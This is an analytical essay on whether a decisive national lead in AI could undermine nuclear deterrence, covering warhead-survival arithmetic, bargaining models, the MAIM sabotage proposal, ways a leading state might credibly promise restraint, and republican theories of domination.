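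Lalwani imagines somebody telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To attack, the president would have to believe the system and risk American cities if it was wrong. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it had an atomic monopoly and so faced no nuclear retaliation.

This argument's weak point is that it relies on leaders distrusting AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, people often trust a new technology too much in its early years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft because they trusted software that mistook the planes for enemies. An AI system that had long been right about other things might persuade a president more easily than Lalwani supposes,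 although that record would not show that it had seen through an enemy's deception.

History suggests that a partial advantage is possible. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. This advantage never came close to making a disarming attack possible, but the Soviet Union was slow to respond to it.

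### How many warheads would survive

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of 600, 30 would remain. With 620, 31 would remain. Missile defence could reduce the number that reached their targets:

| Share destroyed | Warheads surviving, out of 620 | Getting through if defences stop half | Getting through if defences stop nine in ten |
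|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | 31 | 6 |
| 95% | 31 | 15 or 16 | 3 |
| 99% | 6 | 3 | fewer than 1 |

An attacker would have to do extremely well at two very difficult tasks to bring the average number of warheads that get through below one. Even then, some might still get through. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has perhaps 4,400 usable warheads, so an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 220.

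The figure of 31 probably overstates how well China could retaliate today. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think it may have had no more than 34 deployed in January. A surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of those 34 and prevented China from using its stored warheads would leave it with one or two. In a crisis China would presumably deploy more warheads, so it would be most vulnerable when nobody expected an attack. China is already reducing this weakness. The US Department of Defense reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China is developing a system to warn it of incoming missiles.

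Whether 31 warheads, or three, would deter an attacker is a political question. Most academic specialists think that an attacker who destroyed 90 per cent of an arsenal would gain almost nothing, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker's country. American governments have long preferred an approach called damage limitation, which holds that there is a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and that being able to reduce the damage makes American threats more believable.

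The academic view seems the better guide to whether a sane government would deliberately start a nuclear war. No American president would have accepted the loss of two cities to disarm the Soviet Union in 1985. A state with a large lead in AI might also see less reason to gamble, because it could expect to grow stronger each year it waited. But the damage-limitation view may better describe how governments behave once a crisis has begun, when they might have to choose between losing two cities and losing twenty.

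### What a large lead in AI might change

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming attack has always been physically possible and that the main obstacle is cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A leading state could then afford tens of thousands of space-based interceptors and enough satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, while its rival still paid the old prices.

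His argument uses a Cold War idea called the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always exhaust the side building defences. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the side building defences would have the advantage.

Going from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold cut, however, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, which could still carry cheap decoys. His figures are only illustrations, but his evidence also falls short of a tenfold cut. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, he finds that research, development and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, the companies'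 costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. Reaching a tenth would also require large savings in manufacturing and components, which Pimpale thinks are possible. For example, he says the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand dollars, because manufacturers make so few that the price of each one has to cover a large share of the testing and research costs.

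He also thinks AI could weaken the moral barrier. More accurate missiles could destroy their targets with much smaller warheads and little or no fallout, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The kind of horror Truman felt at killing women and children would then restrain a leader less. But this estimate assumes that the attack succeeds, and if it failed, retaliation could still kill millions.

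*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates the problem using the Columbia class, the twelve submarines that will carry American nuclear missiles for much of this century. In its scenario, by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors go ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, reaching the point people might otherwise have expected in 2130. The last submarine would not yet have gone on its first patrol in 2040, and its service is planned to end fifty years before 2130.

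The example is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues do not forecast when AI will reach any particular ability. Faster research would also help designers of quieter submarines and better decoys, and somebody would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. But a submarine takes years to build and serves for decades, so a navy has to decide now what its submarines will need to hide from in the 2070s. Research that outpaces shipbuilding is dangerous even if AI ultimately favours neither hiding submarines nor finding them.

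Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance in AI could change their conclusion. For Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, its rivals go through periods of vulnerability, some of which they might not be aware of. For example, they would see thousands of new satellites, but they might not notice that the leader had started using much better software to analyse images it already had.

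Goldstein and Salib are unsure which side is right. They warn against both underrating AI and assuming it will be able to do anything. They note that nuclear warheads rest on technology from the 1940s, and that outsiders cannot directly hack weapons that are not connected to a network. But they think if one state did disarm all the others, it could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world.

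Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that anyone can settle the matter in advance. They suggest that people predicting whether a superintelligent AI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason to be uncertain whether deterrence would survive, but it gives no reason to expect failure. Greater intelligence alone would not remove the limits Winter-Levy and Fearon describe, such as missing information and the impossibility of testing.

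### Bargaining when the deterrent is in doubt

A leading state could benefit from its rival's weakness without ever attacking. Fearon's auction helps to show how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading state and a weaker one are quarrelling over a border province. The weaker state values the province at 10, the leader values it at 5, and each expects to lose 100 in a nuclear war. The weaker state will accept a risk of war of up to 10 per cent to keep the province, but the leader will accept only 5 per cent, so the leader backs down when the risk reaches that level.

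Now suppose the leader believes that AI would let it destroy most of its rival's weapons, so that its loss from a war would be only 33. It will now run a risk of up to 15 per cent, and the weaker state backs down at 10 per cent. The province changes hands although nobody has fired a shot and the weaker state still has all its warheads. The crisis is also twice as dangerous, because the risk rises to 10 per cent before either state backs down. All this would happen even if the leader's belief were false.

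Doubt of this kind weakens a state's hold on secondary interests long before it threatens the state's survival. If the dispute were over the survival of the weaker state's government, which that state might value at 60, it would run a risk of up to 60 per cent. The leader, still valuing the prize at 5, would accept a higher risk only if it put its own losses from a nuclear war below about 8. This fits Fearon's observation that a huge superiority in nuclear weapons has given the United States no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing its own.

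Some scholars think governments pay more attention to such advantages than Fearon's theory suggests they should. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books that try to explain why nuclear states have kept competing, although an influential theory holds that mutual deterrence should reduce the pressure to do so. If these scholars are right, a modest improvement in one side's chances might affect bargaining even if it fell far short of making a disarming attack possible.

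Uncertainty also restrains the leading state, which cannot be sure that its AI has found every weapon. The Modern War Institute expects such doubt to encourage arms races but perhaps make a first strike less tempting. A state unsure of its deterrent may thus be fairly safe from a planned attack but still have to give way more often in lesser disputes.

### More weapons, more movement and faster launch

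A state that fears for its deterrent can build more weapons. A country with 620 warheads would have 31 left after an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them. If the attacker could destroy 99 per cent, the country would need 3,100 warheads to have 31 left. China might manage this expansion over many years, but North Korea almost certainly could not. Pimpale warns that if AI had made weapons much cheaper for the state leading in AI, that state could keep up with each expansion for less money than its rival spent. He adds that the rival could also try to slow the leader's AI programme by sabotage or attack, but only before the gap became too large.

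Moving and hiding weapons is often cheaper than building them, and a rival can do it without matching the leader's AI. But Winter-Levy notes that missile trucks are more likely to have accidents when they drive faster. Submarines that communicate less to avoid detection are also harder for their own governments to control.

Launching more quickly is the cheapest response and probably the most dangerous. A country can plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, may have prevented a war by judging the report a malfunction. A government that had cut its decision time to a few minutes would be less likely to catch such a mistake.

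Governments might also authorize commanders in the field to launch, or let machines launch automatically. Goldstein and Salib expect some states to consider "dead hand" systems, which would launch unless somebody kept cancelling the order. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically and immediately if an enemy attack endangered its command system. The Texas National Security Review article predicts that states will take such risks more readily when they have less confidence in their second strike. It names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate.

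These reactions could begin before AI made a disarming attack any easier. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. The leading state has some reason to calm that fear, since a mistaken launch would target its cities. Pruet and colleagues add that a state is less likely to act in haste if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's progress.

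### What would remain for states without nuclear weapons

Even if states can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the AI leader's power over non-nuclear states could grow enormously. Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces better at taking and defending territory from countries without nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think a state far ahead in AI could fight and win wars in such countries with little fear of a nuclear response, provided it left its nuclear rivals' territory alone. China would therefore be secure at home under an American lead, but Vietnam and Venezuela would be much less secure. The Philippines would likewise be much less secure than the United States under a Chinese lead.

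Non-nuclear states would still gain some protection from their stronger neighbours' arsenals. As long as the leader dares not attack its nuclear rivals, those rivals can keep selling weapons, lending money and developing their own AI, which gives smaller countries another source of support. This protection is indirect, and it is unreliable because the nuclear powers might agree not to interfere in each other's regions.

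Allies under a nuclear umbrella would feel the effects before their protectors did. In the auction, a state that values its own survival at 60 may value an ally's at only 4, and would then run a 4 per cent risk to protect it. A small loss of confidence could therefore end the protection of allies while the protector remained safe. If the protector was the AI leader, its promise to defend them would be more believable, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. But its allies would also depend on it more, and would have no nuclear protection against it.

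Some non-nuclear states could build their own bombs, and Japan and South Korea have the engineers to do so. But a new arsenal would be small, and small arsenals are the easiest to destroy. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of twenty warheads would leave one. A leading state that was close to disarming China would also have a strong reason to stop a new nuclear programme before it produced a weapon.

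If AI did let the leading state prevent nuclear retaliation, the other nuclear states would depend on its restraint, like the rest of the world. States without nuclear weapons would lose any protection or alternative to the leader that those powers had offered. They might still make an occupation difficult, but that would not stop a leader that only wanted to destroy a power station, close a port or keep them from building their own AI.

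## Two proposals for keeping an AI leader in check

Writers on AI strategy have worked out in some detail two options for a government that expects AI to weaken its nuclear deterrent. It can try to stop any rival from gaining a decisive lead, or it can try to get the likely leader to commit to restraint while that leader still has reasons to bargain.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for stopping a leader comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a country about to build AI far better than anyone else's threatens its rivals whether or not it can control that AI. If it keeps control, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have strong reason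 to corrupt its training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A government that expects this will not try to race ahead. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

They predicted that states would behave this way and also recommended it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) separates the prediction from the recommendation and breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as leader and China as the state that feels threatened. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power under an American monopoly at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington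 would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps occur.

Delaney considers attacks that escalate from hacking and unattributed sabotage, such as paying American criminals to cut a data centre's cables, to killing researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. A six-month delay is slightly shorter than China's average lag from 2023 to 2025, so one successful attack might bring China almost level but would not keep it there.

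### Knowing when to strike

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. But AI improves gradually, and a leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Qin took its neighbours' cities in much the same way. One natural trigger would be AI starting to improve itself, but AI companies already use their models for research, and nobody can say exactly when that help becomes self-improvement. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers disagreed about whether such red lines would work. One of them observed that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that worries people. For example, a limit on computing power is easy to state, but a better training method could produce the same dangerous model with less.

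A rival also has to know what the leader is doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of it are often inaccurate, so two governments could honestly disagree about who is ahead. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore follow American progress closely through spies and still fail to predict its consequences.

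Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Delaney adds that a worried government could start with a small cyberattack, which would show the leader what that government would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate. These replies are fairly convincing for a race that lasts years, but weaker if the decisive stage takes weeks, because there would be little time for warnings.

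In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that computing power is concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. They may both be right, since interrupting one huge training run means damaging only a few sites, rather than the hundreds it would take to cripple a country's whole AI industry.

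### Escalation

Mazarr's more serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able to attack first and to threaten constantly to do so. Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and an ambiguous report could start a war.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how deterrence could lead to a mistaken attack. If AI companies became very hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a new model there. They do not reject deterrence, however, because they think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot tell which risk is greater. A slowdown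 would also give researchers more time to make AI safe.

The plan would also need the leader to stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work should build its data centres in remote places, away from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. It should also avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing. Mazarr instead recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities. Governments will probably prefer Mazarr's advice, because weak security also makes models easier to steal, and a stolen model can be used by people far less cautious than a rival government.

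### A threat with an expiry date

Any state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then block the attack, Mazarr argues. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to show how this differs from a nuclear standoff. An attacker considering a nuclear first strike gains V if it destroys all the enemy's weapons, suffers damage D if it fails, and pays a cost I either way. If π is the chance of success, attacking makes sense only when V is greater than

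V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, the prize would have to be worth about 122 to justify an attack with a 90 per cent chance of success, 1,020 at 50 per cent and 9,100 at 10 per cent. When retaliation is nearly certain, hardly any prize justifies an attack, so both sides can safely wait.

The paper's model of the AI race has no such protection. It assumes that a leader that controls advanced AI dominates the follower completely, and that if the leader loses control of the AI, the follower is ruined too. Both states hurry because waiting is dangerous for each of them. This conclusion depends on the assumption that superior AI prevents nuclear retaliation, which Fearon and Winter-Levy doubt. If they are right, a follower with a secure arsenal has much less to fear from the leader and less reason to sabotage it.

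So MAIM could work only before anyone had a decisive lead. Even then, it would probably only slow AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to keep reducing the computing power a given model needs, until developers no longer depend on giant data centres that a rival can find.

Few states could make the threat. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to carry it out, since Russia has less hope of competing in AI. Countries like Denmark or Vietnam could do almost nothing, and would benefit only if the great powers held each other back. The most hopeful outcome is a bargain. Delaney thinks a China alarmed enough to attack American data centres would probably also agree to limit its own AI if the Americans did the same. A bargain would prevent a single hegemon, but smaller countries would still depend on two powers that had shown they could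 settle the matter between themselves.

Mazarr would rather have the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep investing, and prepare their infrastructure to survive attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment when anyone could gain hegemony. If he is wrong, the resilience he recommends might not be enough, and much would depend on whether the leader kept its promise.

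### Four ways to make a promise costly

In February 2026, Patell and Guest asked how the United States, if it gained a decisive advantage, could make a believable promise to its adversaries not to "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. Their main concern is American security, since a frightened adversary might start a preventive war. The promise is therefore narrow. A leader could keep it and still cut other countries off from AI models or threaten them with tariffs, as Washington did in 2026 to allies whose survival was never in question.

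A promise is weak evidence of a state's intentions if the state loses nothing by making or breaking it, so states try to attach losses to their promises. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these losses by when the state bears them and whether its later behaviour changes their size.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does later behaviour change the cost? | Example |
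|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party |

Scholars developed these ideas mainly to explain threats. A government that pays to mobilise its army shows that it may really fight. A government has more difficulty showing that it will refrain from doing something, particularly something that will become much easier later.

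Patell and Guest identify two reasons for this. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might not restrain a United States that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that US aims may change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders become more ambitious once domination looks easy.

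### Why an aggressive state would copy the signals

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why most costly signals fail. The leader is either restrained, and would gain nothing from trampling the rival, or aggressive, and would gain a lot. The rival cannot tell which, but it can start a preventive war before the leader's advantage arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 20 in such a war, that an aggressive leader would gain 100 by trampling the rival, and that the rival would lose 400 if trampled.

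A restrained leader would accept up to 20 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because peace saves it 20 and lets it collect the 100 later. An aggressive leader would therefore readily accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader bears them whether or not it keeps its promise.

Tying hands works differently, because the penalty falls only on a leader that breaks its pledge. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive leader will make the pledge, wait until it has the advantage, and then break the pledge for a net gain of 70. If the penalty is more than 100, even an aggressive leader will keep its pledge. The rival still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, but it can rely on the pledge either way. Reducible costs can work in the same way. In both cases the penalty must exceed everything the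 leader could gain from domination.

It is hard to see where such a penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by cooperating less in future, and a dominant state may not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have some downside, because Americans might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling the world as tyrants. Delaney adds that domination might still be expensive for a state certain of victory, for instance because it diverted resources from a booming economy. These are reasons for hope, but they depend on what the leader wants.

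The chance that the leader's aims will change makes matters worse. With the numbers above, the rival will prefer war if it thinks the chance of being trampled is higher than 5 per cent (20 divided by 400). If a restrained leader had a 1 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass 5 per cent in the sixth year. A rival that expected the American advantage to last longer than that would rather fight at once, even if it fully trusted the current president's good intentions.

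### Hostages, locks and obedient machines

The most promising form of reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader would lose by breaking its promise. Money would be a poor choice because of the power shift problem, so Patell and Guest suggest computer chips. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Part of this arrangement might come about anyway, because Leicht's compute-for-access bargain would put American data centres abroad for commercial reasons. But the host would have to be brave enough to destroy the chips, and quick enough to do so before the United States took them back by force.

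Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative devices. Weapons could carry locks that let them fire only after an enemy attack, or that disable them inside certain borders. Important American systems could shut down automatically if the United States struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions were to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Such devices would have to cover most of the leader's arsenal and be impossible to fool. A device can detect its location much more easily than it can determine who started a war.

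The strongest measure would take away the leader's ability to trample anyone, for example by building AI systems that cannot help with such an attack or always refuse to. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Rivals would have to be sure that the known systems had these limits, that no secret data centre was training others, and that nobody had removed the safeguards, which is cheap to do for anyone who has a model's weights. The guarantee would also have to apply to every later system that these systems helped build, and to weapons based on their scientific discoveries.

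The technical problem is still unsolved. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. Solving the problem would also carry a risk, because a technique that could lock respect for other countries' sovereignty into every future AI could also lock in something much worse.

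### Why restraint may still be worth the effort

Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. They think a more realistic rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain it, and what the United States would do with it.

These doubts reduce how much reassurance the rival needs to stay at peace. Suppose it sees a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then trample the rival. The overall risk is 10 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent at which the rival would choose war. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 4 per cent and the rival would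 no longer attack, though it would still be deeply suspicious.

This is a good argument for making the effort, and it suggests that several weak measures could be useful together. The United States could appoint officials with a record of caution, write respect for sovereignty into the instructions for government AI systems, and keep talking to its rivals so that they would notice any change in its aims. But some measures could backfire. New rules on AI weapons, for example, might convince a rival that such weapons were close. And a 4 per cent chance of being trampled may be low enough to prevent a war, but the rival's survival would still depend on the leader's choice.

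### Would voters, courts and companies protect foreigners?

If the leading state is a democracy, its own institutions may restrain it when other states cannot. The US Congress has occasionally protected foreigners this way, as in 1973, when it cut off money for the bombing of Cambodia. By then, though, more than 50,000 Americans had died in the wider war in Indochina. A government fighting with machines would put fewer of its own voters in danger, so it would probably face less pressure at home to stop.

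The law also leaves presidents a lot of freedom. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents have launched more limited attacks without its consent, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. Patell and Guest suggest that presidents should have to consult Congress before any use of force against a foreign state. The wording of that rule would matter. A 2014 reform bill defined a significant conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an AI-directed attack on another country's missiles or computer networks might involve no soldiers and finish within an hour. If the operation were secret, the president could limit notice to eight members of Congress.

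American courts can stop a president, but usually to protect someone with rights under American law. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution. When a federal court ruled against Trump's worldwide tariffs in May 2025, foreign exporters stood to gain, but the businesses that had sued were American. In June, foreigners also benefited from complaints by American companies that had lost access to Anthropic's models.

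Companies might refuse to help. Anthropic's refusal to help the Pentagon with fully autonomous weapons did more for foreigners than its other refusal, which concerned surveillance of Americans. The company also obeyed the June order despite disagreeing with it. A government with its own copy of a model, or a more willing supplier, would not need that company's consent.

A Chinese leader would face even fewer formal limits, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party and its legislature hardly ever rejects a government proposal. Domestic institutions make some abuses less likely in a democracy, and people in weaker countries have good reason to care which kind of state leads. But when a democracy's voters want something at foreigners' expense, those institutions may carry out their wishes.

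### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI, to be called the Manchester Compact. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to agree the compact there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

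- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong, and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The compact does not exist yet. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. If the G20 adopted the proposal, it would mostly affect how companies develop and test AI. G20 declarations are political promises, and the British announcement mentions no penalty for a state that ignores one.

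It also doesn't address how a leading state may use AI against other countries. Burnham's main principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, and a hegemon with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy it. The fourth guardrail might even help such a state, which could cite it when cutting off foreigners, much as Washington cited national security in June. Burnham's proposal is meant for a different danger, AI that improves itself without human direction.

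The compact could still help weaker states indirectly. They would learn more from incident reports and independent tests about what the leading models can do, and Britain has offered other countries the institute's expertise. Governments that know a rival is pulling ahead have a better chance of forming a coalition or demanding guarantees in time.

### Promises the leader can take back

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an arrangement that would be harder to cancel. AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant processor that enforced agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The rules could change only if all the member states, or a large majority of them, signed the change with their own cryptographic keys. No government could abandon the rules overnight, but a country able to make its own chips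 could leave gradually by producing chips without the processor, which would give the others some warning. A state could also secretly defeat the processors in its own chips and then veto any repair, leaving only the others bound.

Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a narrower guarantee, in which it keeps its technological lead and promises not to threaten anyone's sovereignty. Weaker states have reason to ask early for limits on the lead itself or for a share in the technology. If they accept the narrower guarantee, the leader may years later invent something the agreement's drafters did not foresee, and by then the weaker states may no longer have the strength to renegotiate.

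The leader would give up some of its power if it put its chips under another country's control or accepted rules that it could not rewrite alone. If it only promised to behave, it would keep all of that power and could break the promise whenever it chose. Other states would then be in the same position as the American colonists after Parliament repealed the Stamp Act. These states might go decades without interference, but they would still have to stay on good terms with the leader because it could withdraw its promise.

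## Arguments that the difference is one of kind, and the replies

Defenders of a well-meaning AI leader can reply that weak states already depend on strong ones, and that anyone who accepts this cannot consistently reject the leader. The case against them has five steps:

1. Strong states already dominate weaker ones.
2. People can tolerate this only because the weaker states, alone or together, can impose costs that matter to the strong ones.
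3. A decisive lead in AI would remove those costs or make them too small to matter.
4. A decisive lead would therefore lack the feature that makes present domination tolerable.
5. So a person can accept the present order and reject a decisive AI lead without inconsistency.

This is a claim about kind because the reason for accepting a lesser lead does not support accepting a decisive one. A worker who puts up with a harsh employer because she could find another job does not thereby have a reason to put up with an employer she can never leave. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open whether something other than costs, such as the leader's decency or a vote in its decisions, might make a decisive lead tolerable.

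The claim that the costs of dominating other states would disappear is a forecast, but the claim that only those costs make domination tolerable can be challenged now. People also put up with American power because they approve of how Washington uses it, or because they see no way to change it. But resignation doesn't make domination tolerable, and approval lasts only as long as the good behaviour does. When American goodwill towards Denmark ran out in January 2026, the expected cost of taking Greenland still protected the island. Approval explains why people are content while a hegemon behaves well, but they also need a reason to expect to survive if it changes its mind.

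### When a demand is worth pressing

A simple model shows how a gradual loss of these costs could change what happens quite suddenly. Suppose a hegemon presses a demand on a weaker state only if

G > pW + M + C

G is what the demand is worth to the hegemon, p is the chance that pressing it leads to war, and W is what the hegemon would lose in that war. M is the trade and cooperation the hegemon would lose, and C is what it would lose from a coalition's response. Exit options mostly affect M, because a state with another partner loses less by withdrawing its cooperation.

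Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hegemon wants a harbour worth 10 to it, and that p is 0.05, W is 400, M is 15 and C is 5. The deterrent, pW + M + C, is 20 + 15 + 5 = 40, so the hegemon leaves the harbour alone. If AI halves W, M and C, the deterrent falls to 20 and the hegemon still leaves the harbour alone. If AI cuts them to a tenth, the deterrent falls to 4 and the hegemon demands the harbour.

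The hegemon makes its demand once the deterrent falls below a quarter of its original size. If the deterrent starts at 40 and shrinks by 4 a year, it is still 12 after seven years, and the hegemon has demanded nothing. In the eighth year it falls to 8, and the hegemon makes its demand. Someone who judged the danger by the hegemon's behaviour during the first seven years might have concluded that its growing power was harmless.

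Other demands have other thresholds. A state resists much harder when its survival is at stake, and its neighbours are more alarmed, so the deterrent is far larger. With W still at 400, the numbers might look like this:

| Demand | G | pW | M | C | Deterrent today | Worth pressing once the deterrent falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trade concession | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 75% of today's level |
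| A harbour | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 25% |
| The end of the state's independence | 15 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 300 | 5% |

If all the costs fall by a tenth of their original level each year, the hegemon can profitably demand the trade concession in the third year, the harbour in the eighth and the state's independence in the tenth. At that point every demand it values at all is worth pressing, so only its own wishes limit what it does. Pettit calls this the limit case.

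Abruptness is weaker evidence of a difference in kind than it may seem. A real hegemon could make thousands of demands, each with its own threshold, and can only guess at p and W, so its overall behaviour might worsen fairly smoothly even though it either makes each demand or doesn't. The bottom of the table offers better evidence. A state that has lost a harbour can still defend the rest of its territory, but one that exists only because nobody has bothered to abolish it has no protection left to lose.

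The losses that deter the leader would probably not shrink together either. Suppose AI makes trade and coalitions irrelevant to the leader but leaves nuclear retaliation intact. M and C fall to zero, but the deterrent for a nuclear state's harbour is still 20, so the state keeps it. A state without nuclear weapons might inflict a loss of only 40 in a war. Its deterrent today is 2 + 15 + 5 = 22, which is enough, but it falls to 2 once trade and coalitions stop counting. The same AI lead could therefore be a difference of degree for India and something much worse for Denmark.

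AI can also change what the leader wants. A very rich hegemon might not care about a harbour, but it might value stopping another country's AI programme at 50. That exceeds the present deterrent of 40, so the hegemon would make that demand even before any check had weakened.

### Domination as a capacity

The complaint about an AI leader rests on republican theory, but that theory can be used to argue that the leader's power would not be new. If a state dominates others whenever it is able to interfere with them, even if it never does, the United States already dominates most other countries. It can impose sanctions on them, cut them off from its technology and, in many cases, invade them. An AI leader could interfere with more states and in more of their affairs, so the difference would be in scope.

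But Pettit's definition requires a power to interfere more or less at will, which a hegemon that would lose 40 to gain 10 doesn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related answer to the complaint that republicans see domination everywhere, which counts only what a person can do without risking punishment by others, not everything physically possible. Most people walk past stronger strangers without worrying because the law would punish an assault, which makes the stranger, in Lovett's word, "ignorable". For decades Denmark could ignore the possibility that American forces might seize Greenland, but it stopped doing so in January, when it sent explosives for wrecking the runways.

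Pettit also distinguishes dominating a choice from dominating a person. Domination in any choice may be somewhat bad, but it is undoubtedly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices a person needs to flourish in a given society. His examples include moving house, associating with others and making contracts. A comparable list for states might include choosing a government, holding territory, arranging defence and picking allies, but Pettit does not draw up such a list or apply the distinction to AI.

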